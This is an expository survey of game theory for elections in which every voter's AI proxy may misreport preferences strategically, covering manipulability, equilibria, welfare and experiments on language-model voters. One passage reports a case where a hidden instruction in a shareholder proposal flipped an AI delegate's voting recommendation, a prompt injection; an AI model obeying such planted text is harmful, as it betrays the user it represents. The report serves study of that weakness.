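# Equilibria when every voter's AI proxy reports preferences strategically

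## Voting rules, misreporting and what an AI proxy changes

A voting rule takes a report from each member of a group and returns one outcome. The report can be a single name, a ranking of the candidates or a number, and it need not match what the person wants. Voters have always had reasons to misreport. For example, a supporter of a candidate with no chance often does better by backing a tolerable one who might win. Economists and computer scientists have built a large body of theory on what happens when everybody votes strategically. Most of it assumes that voters follow the tally, never tire and always find the ballot that serves them best, which describes software fairly well but people poorly.

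A *proxy* is an AI agent that submits a report for one user and chooses whichever report gets that user the best outcome. Under *universal delegation*, every participant uses a proxy. Each proxy's best choice depends on what the other proxies submit, so it is unclear whether the reports ever settle, or on what. It is also unclear whether users should still tell their own proxy the truth, and whether the group ends up better off than under *honest reporting*, where every report matches the true preferences of the person it represents.

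### Four voting rules and an election with 41 voters

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under veto, each voter names one candidate to reject, and the candidate with the fewest rejections wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all $m$ candidates. A ballot gives $m-1$ points to its first choice, $m-2$ to its second, and so on down to zero for its last, and the candidate with the most points wins. Instant-runoff voting also uses rankings. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to their next remaining choice, until one candidate is left.

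Take 41 voters and three candidates. Seventeen voters rank A first, C second and B third (A>C>B for short), 15 rank B>C>A, and nine rank C>A>B. If everyone reports honestly, the four rules disagree:

| Rule | Honest tally | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 17, B 15, C 9 | A |
| Veto | rejections: C 0, A 15, B 26 | C |
| Borda | C 50, A 43, B 30 | C |
| Instant-runoff | C drops out, then A 26, B 15 | A |

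In two-way majority votes, C beats A by 24 to 17 and B by 26 to 15. C is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the candidate who beats every other candidate in such votes. If everyone votes honestly under plurality, A still wins because few voters rank C first, even though none rank C last.

### Misreports, best responses and equilibria

A misreport is profitable if, with everyone else's reports held fixed, it gives the voter an outcome she prefers to the one her honest report would give. Conitzer and Walsh give a simple example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters use plurality, with ties broken alphabetically. One votes for a, another votes for b, and the third prefers c to b and b to a. Her honest vote for c creates a three-way tie, which goes to a, her least preferred candidate. If she votes for b instead, b wins.

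Let $f$ be the voting rule, $a_i$ voter $i$'s report and $a_{-i}$ everybody else's reports. The report $a_i$ is a *best response* if no alternative $a_i'$ gives an outcome $f(a_{-i}, a_i')$ that voter $i$ prefers to $f(a_{-i}, a_i)$. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports in which every report is a best response, so no voter can gain by changing only her own. Reports in an equilibrium need not be honest, and they need not affect the outcome. In a large electorate, most voters cannot change the winner most of the time, and when a voter cannot, every report she could make is a best response.

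The honest plurality ballots in the 41-voter election are an equilibrium of this kind because no supporter of B or C can unseat A alone. A leads B by two votes, so if one of C's supporters switches to B, A still wins 17 to 16. If one of B's supporters switches to C, C has only ten votes.

Under Borda the same voters face a harder problem. If everyone votes honestly, C wins with 50 points to A's 43. A's 17 supporters can lower C's score by ranking C last. If eight to twelve of them do this, A wins. If all 17 do, C falls to 33 and B, the candidate they like least, wins with 47. To choose a good ballot, a proxy for one of these voters needs its user's preferences and at least an estimate of how many other proxies will rank C last.

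The standard way to model this is to let voters see the current tally and revise their votes. The basic version, as described in Meir's *Iterative Voting* (2017), assumes that voters know exactly how the others currently vote, treat each round as the last, and change their votes only in ways that help them. A designer can build a proxy that satisfies the last assumption. The designer also chooses whether the proxy treats each round as the last, and a sophisticated proxy might not. Exact knowledge of the other votes depends on the election's organiser, since a proxy can respond to a live tally only if the organiser publishes one.

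### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

One might hope for a voting rule under which proxies never have cause to misreport. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that no acceptable one exists, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently in a paper of 1975. In the version that Conitzer and Walsh state, the theorem covers any rule that always returns exactly one winner, chooses among three or more candidates and accepts every possible ranking from every voter. Any such rule has at least one of these properties:

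- it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite wins whatever the others report;
- it is imposing, meaning that some candidate cannot win under any set of reports;
- it is manipulable, meaning that for some set of true preferences, some voter has a profitable misreport.

Few groups would accept a dictator or a candidate who can never win, so in practice the rule is manipulable.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived this from a broader result that bears more directly on proxies. Among procedures without an element of chance, whatever participants submit to them, only trivial ones guarantee every participant a strategy that is best regardless of what the others do. Redesigning the ballot therefore can't produce a fixed formula that always turns a user's preferences into the best submission, and a proxy seeking the best outcome for its user has to take the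 other reports into account.

Dropping any one of the theorem's conditions allows rules that give no voter a reason to misreport. With only two candidates, majority vote is such a rule. Allowing chance helps less than one would expect, because Gibbard later showed that a random rule is proof against misreporting only if it is a lottery over rules that each either count a single voter's ballot or allow only two candidates to win.

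Restricting the preferences is more promising. In the 41-voter election, the three rankings fit on a line that runs from A through C to B, and each voter likes candidates less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Conitzer and Walsh point out that the median rule, which elects the favourite of the middle voter along the line, is then immune to misreporting and always picks the Condorcet winner. Here the middle voter is the 21st from A's end, and she supports C. But the preferences have to be single-peaked already. An organiser who simply rejected all other rankings would, as Conitzer and Walsh put it, be forcing voters to manipulate.

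The theorem establishes only that a profitable misreport exists under some set of preferences, not how often one occurs. Plurality is manipulable, but no voter in the 41-voter election has a profitable misreport when the rest are honest. Meir adds that with many voters the starting outcome is almost always an equilibrium already.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether misreporting does any harm. Conitzer and Walsh raise this doubt. If plurality voters abandon a hopeless third candidate, they write, the winner may be the one an honest runoff would have chosen, "and is that so bad?" They answer by listing possible harms. A popular candidate may lose only because everyone expects her to, and the published votes then don't show how much support she had. Badly informed voters cast less effective ballots than well-informed ones, and everybody puts effort into tactics.

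AI proxies could ease some of these problems but not others. If everyone has an equally good proxy, the gap between informed and uninformed voters narrows, and voting strategically takes people little effort. The self-fulfilling expectation and the loss of information remain, and that loss could get worse because proxies would misreport more consistently than people do.

### Faithful proxies, optimising proxies and human representatives

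Much of the current writing on AI representation concerns a different kind of agent. A *faithful proxy* passes on its user's preferences unchanged, whatever the others report, and the difficulty lies in learning those preferences. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model exactly this. A user with preference $\theta$, a point on a line, decides how much to reveal to an AI representative. On average the representative then reports

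$$\lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the AI's prior idea of what people in general want and the weight $\lambda$ rises with the amount revealed. The team decision is the average of the reports. There is strategy in this model, but all of it lies between user and representative: revealing more takes effort, and Chen and colleagues find that users with opposed preferences reveal more than users who agree, because each wants to stop the other from dragging the decision away. The representative itself never looks at the other reports.

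An optimising proxy takes its user's preferences as given and chooses the report that best serves them given how everyone else is voting, even if that report is not the honest ballot. Below, "proxy" without an adjective always means this kind. It differs from an AI "trustee", which may depart from the user's wishes because of a judgement about what is good for the user. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) has language models vote on behalf of a person described in a short biography, either as that person's delegate or as a trustee that considers the person's long-term interests.

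A human representative usually holds many people's votes. An asset manager, for example, votes the shares of thousands of fund investors. In liquid democracy, where people may vote directly or pass their vote to someone they trust, the strategic decision becomes whom to delegate to, and *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (2026) models that choice. Software can also fill the representative's role. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) describes Proxy IQ, a system with which JPMorgan's asset-management arm is replacing outside voting advisers. It analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. One system advising on a large block of votes is very different from a population of proxies that each serve a single user.

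### Where AI proxies have been proposed or tried

Shareholder voting is the most developed case. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each mutual fund investor an AI representative trained on that investor's stated preferences. It would estimate the probability that the investor supports a given proposal, and the fund would add up the estimates, weighted by the size of each holding. More investors seem to want a say in these votes. Only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot of a scheme that lets them pick a voting policy from a menu, but Vanguard (2026) reports more than half a million participants this year. In a January 2026 speech, Brian Daly, head of the investment-management division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, invited investment advisers, who vote on behalf of their clients, to imagine an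 AI agent that assesses proxy statements against the adviser's own "expressed values" and recommends votes. He called this "a near-term reality" (*SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, CLS Blue Sky Blog).

In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall gave a Claude model an account of his views on corporate governance and asked it about a shareholder proposal at Microsoft. It recommended the vote he would have cast, for the same reasons. When he added an invisible instruction to the proposal's text, the recommendation flipped. Hall expects the same weakness wherever AI reads ballot measures for voters, and he does not intend to let his delegate vote unsupervised again soon.

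Proposals for public elections are more speculative. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, discusses proxies that could vote on hundreds of ballot measures, and even a legislature of millions of proxies. Researchers have so far tested only AI advice to voters. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial of an AI voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Yellow's *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder* reports that Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, has proposed personal AI agents that vote for their users in online organisations.

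Habermolt, a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users, is the closest existing system to universal delegation. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report 159 agents and 140 deliberations in *Habermolt*. Each agent learns its user's views in an interview, may write candidate statements, and ranks all the statements in a deliberation. The platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a ranking rule based on pairwise majorities, and recomputes it whenever a ranking changes. Agents can therefore revise their rankings in response to one another over weeks, much as in Meir's iterative model.

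None of these proposals requires the proxy to look for profitable misreports, and many wouldn't reward them. A shareholder resolution or an ordinary ballot measure is a yes-or-no question, so if the majority decides and the user cares about each question separately, the honest vote is always a best response. Other voting formats can reward misreporting. *Rewiring Democracy* anticipates ballots with "an elaborate menu of options", to which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply, as it already does to Habermolt's rankings. Fulay and colleagues allow a fund to split its votes in proportion to the summed probabilities, so a proxy that puts its user's chance of support at 0.6 would do better for her, on average, by reporting 1.

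Low and Duys, who built Habermolt, concede in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that its aggregation "can be gamed", for instance by a user who pushes an agent towards a more extreme position, and they call for game-theoretic analysis. A user may be able to turn a faithful proxy into an optimising one with little more than an instruction, provided the AI can find misreports that benefit the user.

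### Welfare and distortion

To judge whether proxies leave people better or worse off, one needs a measure that doesn't depend on the reports. The usual choice gives voter $i$ a utility $u_{ij}$ for candidate $j$ and defines the *welfare* of $j$ as the sum over voters, $\mathrm{sw}(j,u)=\sum_i u_{ij}$. A voting rule sees only rankings, so it can miss the candidate with the highest welfare. The *distortion* of a rule $f$ is the worst ratio this can produce:

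$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{u}\ \frac{\max_j \mathrm{sw}(j,u)}{\mathrm{sw}(f(\sigma(u)),u)},$$

where $\sigma(u)$ is the set of honest rankings that the utilities imply. A distortion of 4 guarantees at least a quarter of the best possible welfare. Some limit on the utilities is necessary, because otherwise a few voters with enormous stakes can swamp everyone else. A common convention makes each voter's utilities add up to one.

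The other version places voters and candidates in a space, such as a political spectrum or a map, and counts distance as cost. With $\mathrm{cost}(c,d)=\sum_v d(v,c)$ for candidate $c$ and distances $d$, the ratio turns over:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{\sigma,\,d}\ \frac{\mathrm{cost}(f(\sigma),d)}{\min_c \mathrm{cost}(c,d)},$$

taken over all rankings $\sigma$ and all distances consistent with them. *On the Distortion Value of the Elections with Abstention* (2018) credits the utility version to Procaccia and Rosenschein and the distance version to Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl. Both formulas assume honest rankings. For optimising proxies, one has to feed the rule the equilibrium reports instead and still measure the result by the true utilities or distances.

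In the 41-voter election, suppose A's supporters are indifferent among all three candidates (utility 1/3 each), B's supporters like C as much as B (1/2 each), and C's supporters care only about C. Then A's welfare is about 5.7 and C's is about 22.2, so honest plurality, which elects A, achieves roughly a quarter of the possible welfare. If instead A's and B's supporters care only about their own favourites, while C's supporters like A as much as C, the ballots are the same, but A's welfare is 21.5 and C's is 4.5, so A is the right winner. The range of possible welfare ratios is narrower when preferences are based on distance. Suppose A is at kilometre 0 of a road, C at 4 and B at 10, and each voter lives beside her favourite. The voters travel 186 kilometres in total if A is elected and 158 if C is elected, a ratio of about 1.18.

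So C wins the pairwise majority votes and the Borda count, and quite possibly offers the highest welfare, while A wins the honest plurality vote. Whether universal delegation changes the winner depends on how the proxies are built. If proxies report honestly unless a lie brings a strictly better outcome, A still wins, because no single voter can improve the outcome by lying. If the proxies of B's 15 supporters can coordinate, nine of them can elect C by 18 votes to 17 by switching their votes to C, and all 15 supporters prefer C to A. Other proxies change their ballots even when no single ballot would affect the result, as the voters do in *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026). Those voters all respond to the same poll at once, and each allows for a small chance that other ballots will change before the count.

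## How well AI proxies find profitable misreports

Predictions about strategic proxies assume that a proxy finds the ballot that serves its user best. To do that, it has to know what the user wants, predict what everyone else will report and compute the best report against that prediction. A proxy can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, when the 41 voters use the Borda count, a proxy for one of A's 17 supporters can learn her ranking in a few seconds and has only six possible ballots to compare. Predicting the other reports is much harder. If B's and C's supporters vote honestly and ties go to the alphabetically first candidate, ranking C last helps her only if exactly six of the other 16 A supporters do the same, and hurts her only if exactly 13 do.

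### Knowing the user's preferences

A user can simply state her ranking of three candidates, but with hundreds of ballot measures, her proxy would have the harder task of guessing her views on questions she has never considered. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between random pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models fine-tuned on some of these choices generally predicted the others more accurately than a rule that assumed left-wing volunteers wanted everything in Lula's programme and right-wing volunteers everything in Bolsonaro's. The models were small or old (one was GPT-3.5 Turbo), so current ones may well do better.

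More recently, Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested Gemini 3 Flash without fine-tuning. They gave it the positions of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them, and asked it to recommend a party. For just under 70% of voters, it chose the same party as a standard formula that adds up the distances between voter and party on each issue, weighted by importance. For a slim majority of voters, the recommended party was closer to their views than the one they had voted for.

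However, the disagreements with the formula were lopsided. Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW. This tilt is more worrying than random error because it adds up if many proxies run on the same model, while random mistakes about individual users partly cancel out in a large electorate. Earlier research summarised by Fulay and colleagues found that language models can predict the opinions of majority groups better than those of minorities, though detailed information about the individual reduces this bias.

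Strategic voting makes these errors more harmful because it uses more of the user's preferences. An honest plurality ballot requires only her favourite, but to decide whether to abandon that favourite, a proxy also has to know how she ranks the other candidates. If a proxy for one of B's supporters has her second and third choices reversed, it will have no reason to help C beat A, even though she would want it to.

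### The hope that computation would be too hard

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick started a line of research on how hard it is to compute a profitable misreport. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that misreports sometimes benefit a voter, but this wouldn't matter in practice if they took too long to find. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin showed that profitable misreports are computationally hard to find under the single transferable vote, whose one-winner form is instant-runoff voting.

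Results of this kind usually show that a problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case of such a problem quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a quick method. For example, Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) point out in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* that deciding whether a voter can get a particular candidate elected under this rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow without limit.

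That last condition matters because a voter who knows all the other ballots can try each of the $m!$ possible rankings of $m$ candidates and see who wins. There are 120 rankings for five candidates and about 3.6 million for ten, which an ordinary computer can check. Trying every ranking becomes impractical only at around 20 candidates, when there are some $2.4\times10^{18}$.

Under some rules, a proxy can find a profitable misreport without searching through possible ballots. With the Borda count, a proxy that wants a certain candidate to win should rank that candidate first and the others in order of their current scores, lowest first, so that the strongest rival gets no points. It can try this for its user's favourite, then for the user's second choice, and so on, stopping at the first candidate it can get elected. Instant-runoff has no comparable shortcut, because moving one candidate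 up a ballot can change who is eliminated early and therefore where other people's votes go.

NP-hardness is also a worst-case result, so a method could fail on a few contrived elections and still work on nearly all the ones that actually occur. Holliday and colleagues trained neural networks that manipulated Nanson's rule profitably, but they stopped at six candidates, where there are only 720 possible ballots. Their result is therefore limited evidence about elections with 30 candidates, though the hardness result has no bearing on a committee choosing among six. If the other ballots are known, computing the best ballot will not be the obstacle for most proposed uses of AI proxies.

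### Misreporting on partial information

Usually they aren't known. Holliday and colleagues therefore tested how well a voter can manipulate when she has something like a poll. They trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes, for elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and one type of information about the electorate, and chose a ranking to submit. The six types ranged from the name of the honest winner, through first-place vote counts, to a full table of the margins between every pair of candidates. The researchers measured the profit from a ranking as

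$$\frac{\text{expected utility of the submitted ranking} - \text{expected utility of the honest one}}{\text{utility of the best candidate} - \text{utility of the worst}},$$

averaged over thousands of random elections. The average is negative if a network's misreports do more harm than good.

Of the eight voting rules, Borda was among the easiest to exploit. Networks could exploit it knowing only which candidate wins each two-way majority vote, and fairly small networks were enough. Plurality was also easy to exploit, and knowing the candidates' order by first-place votes was about as useful as knowing the exact counts. But with six candidates, first-place counts were of almost no use against any rule except plurality. This matters for proxies because ordinary opinion polls report little besides these counts.

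Instant-runoff was much more resistant to manipulation. An ideal manipulator who sees every ballot gains more under it than under several of the other rules, but the networks captured only a small part of that gain. Instant-runoff was protected here because the networks didn't know the other voters' rankings, so publishing them all during the vote would remove this protection.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant rules overall, and both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. One set of simulations placed voters and candidates at random on a two-dimensional map, with voters preferring nearby candidates. In these simulations, even the best networks found no profitable way to manipulate Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson, and some would have done better by always voting honestly.

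These networks were far simpler than a modern AI agent, and each handled only one combination of rule, electorate size and number of candidates. A proxy that can write and run code could instead generate thousands of random electorates, discard those that contradict the poll and pick the ballot that does best on average in the rest. Holliday and colleagues mention this method but did not pursue it. It works well if the poll gives little information, since many random electorates will fit. A full table of margins rules out almost all of them, so the proxy may have to generate an enormous number to find enough that fit. The results for simple networks are therefore better read as a minimum for what proxies could do.

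Only one voter in each election was strategic, which is a more serious gap when every voter uses a proxy. Holliday and colleagues say it is an open question what happens when everyone votes strategically. A network that has learned how honest electorates behave could do badly against other manipulators.

Borda's weakness also matters outside formal elections. Public leaderboards often rank AI models by having users compare two anonymous answers and fitting a Bradley–Terry statistical model to the results. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that such rankings implicitly follow the Borda count. A user who wants to lift model A above model B can therefore vote against B whenever it meets some third model, even if B's answer was better. Anonymity provides much of the protection against this, because the user first has to work out which model wrote which answer.

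### Best-responding software against people

Bitan, Gal and colleagues (2013), in *Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees*, put simple voting software into committees with human beings. Three players ranked four budget areas, and the system chose the overall ranking that disagreed least with the three votes. A player scored one point for each pair of areas that the result ordered as she wanted, up to a maximum of six. Everyone knew everyone's preferences, and each committee voted five times. The researchers recruited 335 people and compared them with two programs. One always voted honestly. The other assumed that the other players would repeat their previous votes, and played a best response to those. The average scores were:

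| Other two players | Best-response program | Honest program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.40 |
| Computer agents | 3.79 | 3.12 | 3.09 |

The best-response program did better than people in both settings. In committees with two people, it also did about as well as a hypothetical player who could see the others' votes in advance. The honest program scored nearly as well there, so most of the best-response program's lead over people had little to do with clever misreporting. People lost points because they misreported badly. They voted honestly only about 40% of the time, and less often in later rounds, but their scores did not improve. In an earlier version of the paper, Bitan and colleagues mention that players had a tool for looking up the scores different votes would produce. Calculating scores was therefore not the main problem, and the researchers suspect that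 people could not predict one another's votes.

The program predicted people's votes with a very crude rule. People repeated their previous vote 44% of the time, and on average their votes were closer to their last vote than to their true preferences. A group of proxies that all revise after every round would be harder to predict.

### Language models as strategic voters

A proxy built today would most likely be a language model, and direct evidence on how well these vote strategically is thin. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a benchmark to measure it. A model receives its true ranking, the voting rule and the ballots of four other voters, and then submits its own ballot. Because there are at most five candidates, a program can try every possible ballot and establish exactly which ones would have helped. The benchmark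 has 600 elections under five voting rules, and a profitable misreport exists in half of them. Its main measures are:

- the discovery rate, which is how often the model's ballot improves the outcome when an improvement is possible;
- the optimal manipulation rate, which is how often the ballot achieves the best possible outcome in those same elections;
- the false manipulation rate, which is how often the model submits a dishonest ballot when no ballot could improve the outcome.

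Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to test four models with four prompts but have so far published scores only for simple baselines. A perfect manipulator scores 100%, 100% and 0%, while a voter who fills in ballots at random scores 22%, 21% and 93%. Random ballots gain an average of only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 for the perfect manipulator, because the harm they do almost cancels the benefit.

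The false manipulation rate should be read with care because the 93% figure is only the chance that a random ballot differs from the honest one, whether or not the difference matters. Under plurality, for example, a model that swaps its second and third choices counts as a false manipulator even though only its first choice affects the result. The planned test also limits each response to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so it would show how well a model can simulate an election without much working. A proxy that can run code could try all 120 ballots.

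Researchers have tested language models in a related setting, the matching of people to places at schools or employers, where participants also submit rankings and some rules reward misreporting. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five agents, who all knew one another's preferences, compete for five places. The agents ran on either GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

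Under the Boston mechanism, each place permanently accepts the best applicant who ranks it first, then the remaining places go to people who rank them second, and so on. An applicant who ranks a place she can't get first may find her second choice already full. The profitable misreport, ranking a realistic option first, is easy to spot, and the agents misreported often and mostly successfully.

The agents did much worse under a more complicated rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Ordinary deferred acceptance fills places provisionally, dropping applicants if better ones apply, and an applicant can never gain by misreporting. The adjusted version removes applicants' claims to places they blocked someone else from getting but didn't get themselves, then runs the procedure again. This sometimes makes misreporting profitable, but an agent has to work through several runs to see how.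 Even where a profitable misreport existed, the agents' attempts often left them worse off. Hoshino and colleagues can't say whether the agents misunderstood the rule or overthought it. They also judged success against the outcome if everyone had been honest, so other agents' misreports may explain part of any gain or loss.

Most agents didn't try to misreport. In the cases that allow a comparison with human experiments, they reported honestly 95% of the time under ordinary deferred acceptance and 87% of the time under the adjusted version, compared with roughly 55% and 70% for people. In their reasoning, agents sometimes named the mechanisms and the best strategy, although the prompts contained neither. They may have been recalling published theory as well as working out the incentives, and recall would help less with an unfamiliar rule.

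### Where the assumption holds, and what weak proxies would do

The best-response assumption is reasonable when there are few candidates and the organiser publishes the ballots as they come in, because a proxy can then test every option. For plurality and Borda, publishing the running totals is enough. If proxies have only polls, the assumption is still fairly reasonable for plurality, and for Borda if the polls cover two-way contests. It is much less reasonable for instant-runoff, Minimax or Split Cycle when proxies have only partial information, and for any secret vote in which the other proxies are also guessing.

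A proxy that can't find a profitable misreport may still misreport. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiment, Gemini agents misreported in roughly 10–30% of cases under top trading cycles, a rule under which a misreport can never help. If everyone is honest, that rule always produces an assignment that can't be improved for one applicant without making another worse off. In some job-market versions of the experiment, misreporting was common enough that fewer than half of the outcomes met this standard.

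Weak proxies may also overreact to polls. In *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), groups of 100 simulated voters, run on small open models, chose among seven parties, saw the totals and voted again. The study measured the effective number of candidates, which is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. With Llama 3.1 8B, this number fell from 4.61 to 1.48 in single-winner contests, about what two candidates with 80% and 20% of the vote would give. Some concentration makes sense in such contests, and the prompt warned about wasted votes. But the number also fell from 4.84 to 2.44 when five seats were allocated proportionally, where voters have much less reason to desert a smaller party. This second drop looks more like following the crowd than best response.

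A few such mistakes can decide a close election. If the proxies of three A supporters in the 41-voter plurality election wrongly abandoned A and voted for C, then B, the candidate those three users like least, would win with 15 votes to A's 14 and C's 12.

The outcome also depends on whether proxies make the same mistake. Suppose that under Borda each of A's 17 supporters has a proxy that ranks C last with probability one half, independently of the others. A then wins about 83% of the time, a better result for these users than honest reports would give. If the probability rises to 0.9, too many proxies rank C last and B wins about 92% of the time. Seventeen copies of one model, given the same poll and nearly the same instructions, are more likely to behave like the second group.

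A designer can prevent many of these errors by having the proxy report honestly unless it has calculated that a particular misreport would improve the outcome. This eliminates false manipulation if the proxy can see the other ballots. Otherwise, the calculation is only as reliable as the proxy's forecast of what the other proxies will report.

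## Which equilibria exist, and how a proxy's default behaviour selects among them

Even if every proxy can find the best ballot for its user given how the others vote, that doesn't determine who wins, because a plurality election has an enormous number of Nash equilibria. If all 41 proxies in the running example vote for B, B wins 41 to 0. If one proxy switched, B would still win 40 to 1, so no proxy has a reason to switch, even though 26 of the 41 users like B least. If we add a fourth candidate whom everybody ranks last, a unanimous vote for that candidate is also an equilibrium.

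Most divisions of the vote are equilibria. Moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up closes the gap by two, so no single proxy can change the winner when the leader is at least three votes ahead. With 41 votes and three candidates, the leader has that margin in 801 of the 903 possible divisions, and all 801 are equilibria whatever the users want. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) calls plain Nash equilibrium "effectively useless" for voting.

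To narrow the list of Nash equilibria, we need an assumption about what a proxy does when its ballot can't change the result. Theorists call such an assumption a refinement because it keeps some equilibria and discards the rest. A proxy's designer chooses what it does in this case, whereas a human voter's behaviour depends on psychology.

The mildest refinement forbids only *dominated* ballots. A ballot is dominated if some other ballot does at least as well whatever the other voters do, and sometimes does better. Under plurality, a vote for one's last choice is dominated by a vote for one's first. Duggan and Sekiya (2008) proved that plurality elections always have an equilibrium without dominated ballots. This refinement eliminates the candidate everybody hates and limits B to 15 votes. However, it allows both A's honest win and a unanimous vote for C, so it isn't enough to predict which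 will happen.

### Reporting honestly unless a lie helps

A proxy has *truth bias* if it reports honestly unless a lie brings its user a strictly better outcome. In the formal model, voter $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i(\text{winner}) + \varepsilon \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{ballot } i \text{ is honest}],$$

where the bonus $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the difference in utility between any two candidates. It therefore breaks ties between equally useful ballots but never outweighs a real gain. The unanimous vote for B collapses at once, since each of the 26 proxies whose users prefer someone else can return to an honest ballot at no cost.

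In *Plurality Voting with Truth-Biased Agents*, Obraztsova, Markakis and Thompson worked out which equilibria can remain. Honest ballots are an equilibrium whenever the leader is at least two votes ahead. In any equilibrium with dishonest ballots, all of those ballots go to the winner, and some rival is one vote away from winning. Otherwise, a lying proxy could switch to an honest ballot without changing the result. All of that rival's supporters vote for it.

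These conditions make it possible to list every truth-biased equilibrium of the 41-voter election (with ties going to the alphabetically first candidate, as before):

- Everyone votes honestly, and A wins with 17 votes to B's 15 and C's 9.
- Nine of B's supporters vote for C, who wins with 18 votes to A's 17 and B's 6. If any of the nine went back to B, A would draw level and win the tie.
- Seven of A's supporters vote for C, who wins with 16 votes to B's 15 and A's 10. If any of the seven went back to A, B would win the tie with C.

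Counting the ways to pick the nine or the seven gives 24,453 equilibria in which C wins, one in which A wins, and none in which B wins. But this count predicts the outcome poorly, because proxies that start with honest ballots are already in the equilibrium that elects A and have no reason to change their ballots.

Truth bias can also leave no equilibrium. In an election with eight voters, suppose three rank A>B>C, three rank B>A>C, one ranks C>A>B and one ranks C>B>A. Honest ballots give a tie between A and B, which A wins. The C>B>A voter's proxy then does better by switching to B, which makes B the winner. The C>A>B voter's proxy responds by switching to A, and A wins the tie again. The first proxy's vote for B no longer affects the result, so truth bias makes that proxy return to C. The second proxy's vote for A is then unnecessary, so that proxy also returns to C, and the cycle repeats.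 No other set of ballots is stable either.

Such cases arise only when the race is close. In simulations reported in *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria* (Thompson, Lev and colleagues), most elections with truth-biased voters had at least one equilibrium, and the share approached 100% as the number of voters grew. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) explain in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* that in a large electorate, the candidate who leads under honest voting is very likely to be at least two votes ahead. They also proved that deciding whether a given candidate can win in a truth-biased equilibrium is NP-complete, so with many candidates, an organiser may be unable to work out in advance which of them could win.

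### Small lies and large ones

Under plurality with three candidates, the only sensible lie is to vote for one's second choice. Ballots that use rankings or numbers allow smaller and larger lies, but a truth-biased voter loses the same fixed bonus for any of them. *Distant Truth* (Obraztsova, Lev and colleagues, 2017) replaces this bonus with a penalty $\varepsilon \cdot d$, where $d$ measures how far the submitted ranking is from the true one, such as the number of pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

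An example with 16 voters and six candidates illustrates the difference. Each ballot gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points from top to bottom. Eight voters truly rank candidate c last, and the other eight rank c second-last, just above d. Yet c wins in one truth-biased equilibrium. The eight who truly rank d last all report c first and d last, which leaves c and d tied at 32 points, and c wins the tie. If any one of these eight switched back to an honest ranking, d would win.

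But most of them have also scrambled the other four candidates. Each could keep c first and put those four back in their true order without changing the result. Truth bias treats all untruthful ballots alike, but the graded penalty is smaller for these more truthful ones, so this equilibrium disappears under the graded version. If all eight made this change, their shared favourite, candidate a, would win with 36 points. Obraztsova and colleagues prove that the graded version never adds equilibria to those that truth bias allows. Which ones it removes depends on how $d$ measures distance.

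Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, apply the same idea to reports that are points in space, and use it to bound how much manipulation can worsen the outcome. A voter is *minimally dishonest* if every report closer to the truth would give her a strictly worse outcome. Suppose four users all want the point (0.5, 0). The rule takes the median of the reports in each coordinate, or the midpoint between the two middle values if they differ. Two proxies report (0, 1) and the other two report (1, 1), so the result is (0.5, 1). If one of the last two proxies reported honestly, the result would move to (0.25, 1), which is even worse for its user, so truth bias doesn't remove this equilibrium. A minimally dishonest proxy would instead report (1, 0), which is closer to the truth than (1, 1) and leaves the result unchanged. Once all four proxies correct their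 second coordinate, the result is (0.5, 0).

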